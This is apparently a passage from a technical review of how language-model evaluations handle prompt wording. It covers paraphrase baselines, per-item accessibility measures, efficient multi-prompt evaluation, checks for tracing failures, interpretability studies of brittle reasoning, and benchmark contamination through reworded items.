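### Paraphrase as a baseline for other edits

Researchers often edit one detail of a prompt to see whether a model's answer depends on it. For example, they swap a patient's gender in a medical question and check whether the diagnosis changes. But the edit also changes the prompt's wording, which may itself change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose paraphrases as the baseline for such experiments.

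One experiment used 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, selected because the patient's gender should not affect the answer. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of them after a gender swap and to 14.1% after a paraphrase of one sentence. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment gives no reason to think this model is especially sensitive to gender. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038).

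The paraphrases changed about the same share of tokens as the gender swaps. The similar size matters because larger edits cause more flips. In a separate test on a medical triage question, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens paraphrased went from 5% to 60%. To test for a difference between the two kinds of edit, Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, keeping each question's two edited versions together.

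They then revisited an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style in 100 patient descriptions. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than matched paraphrases. All five involved colorful language and the smaller of two Llama models. Heavy rewrites were hard to match, so the paraphrases often changed fewer tokens than the colorful versions did, which may explain some of the remaining effect.

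Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt were a much weaker baseline than paraphrases. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 the change was not distinguishable from the change produced by paraphrases. Comparison with repeated runs can show that an edit has some effect beyond chance, but a comparison with paraphrases is needed to show that the effect is larger than that of an arbitrary rewording.

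However, two kinds of edit can flip answers equally often for different reasons. A model could respond to gender on some questions and to wording on others. The direction of the changes can help distinguish a gender effect from general sensitivity to wording. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies belonged to professors or nurses, swapping the gender caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than paraphrasing. But making the subject female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. General sensitivity to wording would be unlikely to shift the odds in one direction so consistently.

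The same reasoning applies to content-changing controls. If a model's answer changes from Cardiff to Edinburgh when "Scotland" replaces "Wales" in the question, the relevant baseline is how often a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text also changes the answer to Edinburgh.

### Accessibility profiles

Most of the measures so far average over items. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* instead keeps, for each item, the share of wordings that a model answers correctly. It calls this share the item's accessibility, which is aᵢ in the variance formula. An item is reliable if the model answers every wording correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly. In the first set of four items above, one is reliable, two are brittle and one is absent.

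The profile can be used to estimate what happens when a user tries several wordings. Access@k is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen wordings gets a right answer, and Reliable@k is the probability that all k do. For an item with c right answers among m wordings,

Access@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and Reliable@k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k wordings from m. Averaged over the four items, Access@2 is 71% and Reliable@2 is 42%. Access@k matters when somebody can check each answer and try again, as with a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. Reliable@k is more relevant when a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

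The study tested 18 to 21 models per benchmark, with at least five wordings of each item. For the median model, 55% of TruthfulQA items were brittle, compared with 37% on MMLU and 20% on GSM8K. The figure was 6% on SimpleQA, because most models got most questions wrong in every wording.

Models with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they answer. On MMLU, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy across wordings, but Llama-3 scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. It got fewer items right at least once, but was more consistent on the items it could answer.

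The two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of the 118 pairs with nearly equal averages. This is not very surprising, because Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average accuracy. If two models have the same average, the one that leads on one measure trails by the same amount on the other. The relationship at k = 5 is similar but not exact. The models differed by more than 2 points on both measures in only 11 of the 118 pairs.

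When a model is changed, profiles can also reveal effects that accuracy hides. Turning on the reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by an average of 3.0 points but their share of reliable items by 10.9. On GSM8K, it changed the accessibility of 27% of items on average. The rerun baseline matters here too, because rerunning Qwen3-8B with no modification changed the accessibility of 11.6% of GSM8K items.

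### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts an evaluator needs depends on what the result is for. For an estimate of a model's average score across templates, the standard error from the choice of templates is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of randomly chosen templates. If σ is 5 points, the standard error is 2.2 points with 5 templates and 1 point with 25. According to *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, *ReliableEval* (2025) estimates how many resampled prompts are needed for a stable result. Using more templates doesn't make up for a small benchmark, because the uncertainty from the choice of items remains.

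Estimating the whole range of scores is more expensive. A hundred templates on every item cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary evaluation. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduce a cheaper method called PromptEval, which runs each template on only a few items and estimates the rest. In its basic form, the probability of a right answer to item j under template i is

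P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ is higher for templates that help the model and βⱼ is higher for difficult items. Educational testing uses the same formula, with students in place of templates.

The method works in three steps:

1. Choose the template with the fewest answers so far, pair it with one of the items that have the fewest, and run the model. Repeat until the budget runs out, so that all templates and items get roughly equal coverage.
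2. Fit θ and β to the results.
3. Calculate each template's score from its actual answers and, for the items it wasn't run on, from the predicted probabilities.

Polo and colleagues interpret the 50% quantile of the resulting scores as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. These interpretations hold only if the set of templates resembles what those people would write. Unlike the gap between the best and worst template scores, quantiles do not systematically grow as the evaluator adds templates.

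PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles of scores across 100 templates on MMLU with the compute of two ordinary single-template evaluations, so each template needed only about 2% of the items. But its formula assumes that a template which helps on one item helps on all of them. It can therefore estimate a model's scores under different templates, but it can't identify the items on which a template causes errors.

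For paraphrases of individual items, two wordings may be enough for a first estimate. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* simulated an evaluation with two wordings of half the items, which requires the same number of prompts as one wording of all of them. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 items, the estimates of average accuracy, Access@2 and Reliable@2 were within 5 points of the full results in at least 95% of simulations for every model. With three wordings of a third of the items, Reliable@3 met that standard for only 30% of the models on MMLU and 6% on BFCL, a test of calling software tools. A good estimate of Reliable@2 also gives little information about how many items a model would answer correctly in all of ten wordings.

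## Tracing a failure to its cause and limiting what a pass proves

When a model answers an item correctly but gets its paraphrase wrong, memorization is only one possible explanation, and most of the others are easier to check. An evaluator who checks them in a fixed order can avoid blaming the model for a fault in the test. Evaluators should be similarly cautious about a pass, because a model can learn to give stable answers without learning to use the question.

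### An order for the checks

| Possible cause | Follow-up | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite changed the question | Two people compare the versions without seeing any replies | Both find that the same answer is still the only correct one |
| The scorer misread the reply | Someone reads the stored reply | The reply plainly gives a different answer |
| Chance | Run both versions several times | The original is right nearly every time and the paraphrase wrong nearly every time |
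| Harder words or arithmetic | Reword the item in everyday terms, or let a program do the calculations | The model still fails |
| A shortcut or memorized wording | Remove the question, change its content, and reword newly written items in the same way | The model follows the content changes, does poorly without the question, and loses as much accuracy on the new items |

The order matters because the earlier faults can look like the later ones. A scorer that can't parse "I have chosen option A" will mis-score it in every run, so repeated runs would make the error look like a reliable effect of wording. A paraphrase that drops a condition will also produce the same changed answer every time.

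Running each version five times is often enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a single item. A model with a 50% chance of being right under either wording would get the original right five times and the paraphrase wrong five times only about once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who screens thousands of items will still find a few such cases by chance and should run those again.

Harder wording and memorized wording are the most difficult causes to tell apart, since both can lower accuracy after a rewrite. Długosz and colleagues used Python on GSM-Symbolic, which is one way to take arithmetic out of the comparison. To control for vocabulary, the evaluator can write new items of similar difficulty and reword them in the same way. Suppose the published items lose 9 points and the new ones lose 7. Unfamiliar wording could then explain 7 of the 9 points, leaving about 2 for familiarity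 with the published text.

Several causes can also affect the same item. Ruling out the first four doesn't prove the fifth, because a model may do worse with phrases it has rarely seen, as Janeiro and colleagues found.

### Six models on reworded MMLU questions

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, argue that much of what language models achieve on MMLU is memorization. They tested six models that they describe as frontier models, although all six came out in 2024 or 2025. In one of their three experiments, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of about 100 questions from six subjects. The paraphrased version uses different words throughout. The indirect version describes the main people or things in the question instead of naming them. These are the accuracies in percent:

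| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The first cause to rule out is that the rewrite changed the question's meaning, but Reddy and Karmakar report no check of GPT-4o's rewrites. The largest drops came in subjects where a small change can easily alter the answer. Accuracy on the indirect versions was 19.8 points lower than on the originals in both professional law and moral scenarios, and 2.1 points lower in US history. Law questions often depend on the exact facts of a case, and the moral questions ask whether a character has done something clearly wrong.

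A low score can also come from replies that the scorer couldn't read, and DeepSeek-R1's scores suggest that there were many. It scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, scored 67.7%. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) measured 85.0% for DeepSeek-R1 on a mixture of MMLU, ARC and commonsense questions. Those questions were different but not especially easy, since Choi had selected ones that a smaller Llama model answered unreliably. If DeepSeek-R1 also answered 85% of Reddy and Karmakar's questions correctly, and unread replies counted as wrong, the scorer must have failed to read about 66% of its replies.

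In another experiment, Reddy and Karmakar removed one word from each of 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to supply it. Five of them restored the exact word in 50% to 62% of the questions, but DeepSeek-R1 never did. It also never reproduced a missing answer option exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization," meaning that the model stored the ideas in the questions but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that the scorer compared the missing text with a long reply that included reasoning. Such a reply would never be identical to a single word, but it could easily contain half the words of a missing option. Reading a few of the stored replies would show which explanation is right.

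Chance is a less likely explanation for the largest drops. Llama-3.3-70B's scores are consistent with a test of 96 questions, in which it got 13 fewer right after paraphrasing. By McNemar's test, that loss is significant unless more than 44 of the 96 answers changed between right and wrong. But all the models received the same paraphrases, so a few bad paraphrases could have lowered several models' scores.

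### GPT-4o's improvement on paraphrases

Judging by the published numbers, GPT-4o's apparent 8.9-point gain on its own paraphrases may not exist. Such a gain would fit the advantage a model may have on questions it rewrote.

Every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, except the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Those two equal 10/17 and 9/17, so they probably come from a different set of questions. Reddy and Karmakar's breakdown by subject also gives a different average for the original questions, 66.0% instead of 61.5%, but the averages for the indirect versions agree.

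If the breakdown by subject is correct, the six models answered 380 of 576 originals correctly. The four models from other companies account for 247 of these, which leaves 133 out of 192, or 69%, for the two OpenAI models together. GPT-4o got 65 paraphrases right. That would be an improvement only if it got at most 64 originals right, which would mean that GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, got at least 69. That is unlikely, so GPT-4o probably did slightly worse on the paraphrases too. The average drop would then be 9.5 points for paraphrases and 11.5 for indirect descriptions, compared with the 5.1 and 7.0 points that Reddy and Karmakar report by model.

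### Does an indirect description ask the same question?

An indirect description adds a step to a question. "Which river flows through Vienna?" requires one fact, while "Which river flows through the capital of Austria?" requires two. A person who knows the river but not the capital would fail only the indirect version, and that failure would not suggest that they had memorized the direct one.

Even a small failure rate at this extra step matters. If a model with 66% accuracy identified the right person or thing in 90% of the questions and guessed in the rest, its accuracy would fall to about 62%, which would account for roughly a third of the 11.5 points. An evaluator can measure this effect by asking the model separately what each description refers to, then comparing accuracy only on the items it identifies correctly.

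### What the MMLU study can conclude about memorization

Reddy and Karmakar's evidence for memorization is a link between the accuracy drops and the results of a web search. They searched for 513 questions, nine from each MMLU subject, and flagged a question if its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the results. This flagged 13.8% of them. They say that law, computer science and ethics, where accuracy dropped most, are among the most contaminated subjects.

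Their list of the 15 most contaminated subjects doesn't support this, because it contains none of the six subjects in the paraphrase test. The link for law relies partly on a high rate in professional accounting, and the link for ethics on high rates in philosophy and moral disputes. The paraphrase test also left out every question they had searched for, so no question has both results. Rewording the 513 searched questions and comparing the drop on flagged and unflagged ones would be a much better test.

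Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raised scores in science and mathematics by up to 5.4 points. But they calculate this by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, so the estimate would be positive for any model, even one that had never seen a benchmark.

Their highest estimate, memorization in 72.5% of questions on average, comes from the missing words and options. But a model can often fill such gaps without having seen the question. For example, if three of the options are "True, True," "False, False" and "True, False," the fourth is easy to guess. The comparison with randomly chosen words favors the memorization hypothesis too much, because language models learn to predict words from context. Newly written questions with the same kind of gaps would be a fairer baseline.

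The study therefore supports the conclusion that several models lost around 10 points when GPT-4o reworded these questions. It doesn't establish how much of that loss, if any, came from memorization.

### Looking inside models that fail

The remaining explanations concern what happens inside the model, which researchers can examine directly in open-weight models. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called the internal state, at every position in the text. Researchers can read these states to see what information they contain. Changing the states gives better evidence about causes, because it tests whether the answer depends on them.

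Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used both approaches on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. In 341 pairs they changed only the names, and in 336 they changed only the number format, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars." They counted the share of pairs in which a model solved the original but missed the new version:

| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
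| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These effects are very large for such small edits, and the checks above give reasons to be cautious about them. The main results leave out the accuracy on the originals and a rerun baseline. They also leave out changes from wrong to right, so they don't show how far accuracy fell overall. Writing "5 dollars" in the question might make a model answer "18 dollars" instead of "18," which a strict scorer could mark wrong. Reporting the share of replies the scorer couldn't read in each format would show whether this happened.

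To see where the two versions of a problem diverge, Han and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. The predictions diverged earlier in failed pairs than in stable ones. In Mistral-7B, the average was layer 9.1 for failed pairs and 11.6 for stable pairs. This is only a correlation, and it predicts individual failures weakly. Their best predictor, which measures how often the difference between the two versions grows from one layer to the next, ranked a failed pair above a stable one 68% of the time for Mistral, where chance is 50%, and less often for the other models.

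Han and colleagues then tried activation patching on 60 failures per model. They copied internal states from the model's run on the original problem into its run on the altered one, one layer at a time, and checked whether this restored the right answer. It did in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures are localized, while Mistral's and Qwen's are spread through the network.

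Recovery after patching is causal evidence that the copied states matter, but failures to recover are harder to interpret. Copying the states of all the changed words at a very early layer should almost restore the original problem, provided the two texts line up word for word. "$5" and "5 dollars" may not line up, which could explain some of the low recovery rates. Also, only one or two models represent each type of failure, so the differences could come from the models' training as easily as from their architecture.

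Attempts to repair the failures had little success. Adding an average correction to the models' internal states recovered 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Han and colleagues see this as confirming their classification, but the difference between Llama and Qwen is small enough to be due to chance.

### Why an irrelevant clause leads to a wrong answer

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) provide stronger causal evidence about one kind of failure. They studied the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B on problems from GSM-Symbolic and propose that it solves a problem in four stages: it strips away the story, chooses the operations, inserts the numbers and calculates. In the earlier pens problem, it would drop Maya and the boxes, choose n × k − g, insert 4, 6 and 5, and compute 19.

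They located the choice of operations by comparing problems that differed by one required step. Replacing the internal states of one problem with those of the other had its full effect on the final answer up to layer 22. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 0.21 on a scale where 1 is full transfer. Between these layers, the model had apparently extracted the information that determines the operations from the problem text. In a similar test with problems that differed only in their numbers, the effect dropped at layer 40, which suggests that the model inserts the numbers after choosing the operations.

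Qu and Gomes then added irrelevant clauses like the one about the small kiwis. To control for the possibility that any extra text or number would confuse the model, they also wrote harmless filler clauses of the same length with the same numbers. They took 346 pairs in which the model solved the filler version but failed with the irrelevant clause, and replaced the internal states of the failed version with those of the solved one. Again, the replacement worked fully up to layer 22 and hardly at all by layer 36. The irrelevant clause therefore seems to disrupt the choice of operations, as when a model subtracts the small kiwis.

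The next experiment tested attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Qu and Gomes identified 134 heads in these layers that counteracted the model's use of the irrelevant number. Doubling the output of these heads recovered 51% of the failures. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen heads recovered 19%, so even arbitrary changes to the model can restore some right answers. Han and colleagues had no such comparison in their main patching results, which makes their recovery rates harder to interpret.

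Switching heads off produced a much larger contrast. On problems the model normally solved, accuracy fell to 2% without the 297 heads that worked for or against the irrelevant number, but stayed at 98% without 297 random ones. Two annotators who didn't know which heads were off then sorted 60 failures from each condition. They attributed 91% of the failures to wrong or missing operations when the selected heads were off, compared with 10% when the random heads were off.

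These interventions support a causal claim about where the model chooses its operations, because Qu and Gomes changed a specific part and compared the result with an equally large change elsewhere. However, the random heads came from other layers, so the comparison doesn't show that these heads matter more than others in the same layers. Doubling the heads that favored the irrelevant number also recovered 33% of the failures, which doesn't fit a simple division into helpful and harmful heads. The location of a failure also doesn't show how it arose in training. Training on other word problems could have taught a model to use every number in a problem, even if it had never seen a GSM8K item.

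### Familiar wording and the separation of true from false

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for a link between a model's internal states and familiar wording. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to use those states to separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements with typing errors, extra punctuation, unusual word order, negation or translation. They trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered statement, so poor results couldn't be due to training the probe only on normal text.

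For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly in their original form, but did worse as the wording became less predictable to the model. Haller and colleagues used this predictability as a proxy for how familiar the wording was from training. They checked the proxy on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that wording to which the model assigned low probability was also rarer in that data.

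Separation declined at about the same rate on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, so a correct answer to the original wording doesn't guarantee that the model distinguishes true from false equally well in another wording. But the evidence that unfamiliarity causes the decline is correlational. Typing errors make a statement both unfamiliar and harder to read, and Haller and colleagues don't rule out other causes. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain why translation damaged separation without making the text much less predictable, or why the most familiar subjects weren't always the most robust.

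The back-translation experiment by Janeiro and colleagues comes closer to showing that training wording affects performance, because they changed the training text itself.

### Stable answers can hide unstable processing

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that a template can affect how a model responds to parts of a question even when its answer stays the same. An interaction is the effect that a group of words has together, beyond the effects of its smaller parts. For two words it is

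I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds of the correct answer when the other question and option words are masked. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone.

Qin and colleagues made minor changes to templates, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS," and measured the strongest interactions again. When the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of these interactions in individual examples still changed sign or became more than twice or less than half as strong.

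However, these interactions are computed from the model's outputs on questions with missing words, which are unusual inputs. They add up to the model's output by construction, so they don't necessarily correspond to steps in its processing. The result shows that a model can give the same answer to a complete question under two templates but respond quite differently under each when words are missing. Stability on the complete question is therefore weak evidence of stability on related questions.

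### Training on reworded test items

Contamination can also survive a change of wording. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded test items and then tested them on the originals. A language model rewrote each item, and tried again if a program found that the new version still shared long word sequences with the original. Developers commonly use such overlap checks to remove test items from training data, so these checks would have missed the reworded items.

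| Test | Llama 2 13B before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, only the questions reworded | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| MMLU, questions and options reworded | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |

These models were trained on paraphrases and tested on the original wording, yet they answered most items correctly, so what they learned from one wording carried over to another. A contaminated model, trained on the original wording, could pass a paraphrase test for the same reason. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions also raised the 13B model's score, to 93.7%.

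The experiment was deliberately extreme. The models were trained on the reworded MMLU items 16 times, whereas ordinary training data might contain a few copies of an item among billions of other texts. But Yang and colleagues also found reworded test items in real datasets. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5, contained close versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval programming test. This can happen without cheating, because a language model can reproduce test items when it generates training data.

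One of Yang and colleagues' GSM8K examples shows how a content change might expose the problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 7) × 2 = 18 dollars. The reworded version keeps all the numbers, so a model that has associated the story with 18 will pass. If the ducks lay 20 eggs instead, the correct answer is 26, and a model that still answers 18 has not used the new number. Yang and colleagues did not run this control, so we don't know how often their models would have given the old answer.

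### Training for consistent answers

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. This may be useful, but it makes a later invariance test less informative, especially if the test uses the same kinds of rewording as the training.

Choi did this with questions from MMLU, ARC and two other benchmarks. Each item had three wordings and eight option orders. During training, the model had to restate the question, paraphrase it and confirm that its answer stayed the same. Choi then measured how much accuracy varied between the three wordings of each item. His score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, so a score of 2 means a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and a score of 3 means 12.5. The table converts the scores back into percentage points.

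| Model | Questions | Accuracy, % | Variation between wordings, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

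On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Both measures improved in the other four comparisons. Consistency and accuracy therefore often improve together, but an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the other.

Llama's gains in consistency may also be exaggerated. Choi included only items on which the original Llama model had been inconsistent, so almost any change to that model would probably have made it look more consistent on them. Choi didn't use Mistral's or Qwen's answers to select the items, and those models' variation on general knowledge fell much less. A test set chosen without using Llama's answers would give a fairer comparison.

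*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* examines why it is difficult to train on several templates at once. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters. The thesis introduces a method that follows the majority direction for each parameter and drops the updates that disagree. This nearly halved the variation between templates on the two small models tested, but lowered accuracy somewhat for Llama, though not for Qwen. The advantage disappeared on two 8-billion-parameter models, which were trained by updating only a small set of added parameters.

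The thesis also looks at six examples on which the small Llama model had been particularly unstable. After the new training, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. Another method in the comparison directly penalized differences between the model's outputs under different templates. It helped only on data like the training data, so an evaluator should test with tasks and wordings that the model didn't train on.

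Studies that train models with varied templates can also report higher accuracy without testing invariance. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that did best without a template, on mathematics problems in 13 templates. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 78.4% to 80.4%, depending on the checkpoint, compared with 75.4% for a standard method using a single template. But the main evaluation used one default template, so these scores don't show whether the model became less sensitive to templates.

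The results from Choi and the thesis cover only changes in wording and format, so they don't show whether the trained models still respond to changes in content. A developer could find out by setting aside some items before training and writing a new paraphrase of each, along with an edit that changes the correct answer. If training raises agreement on the paraphrases but also makes the model return the old answer to the edits more often, it has made the model less responsive to the question.
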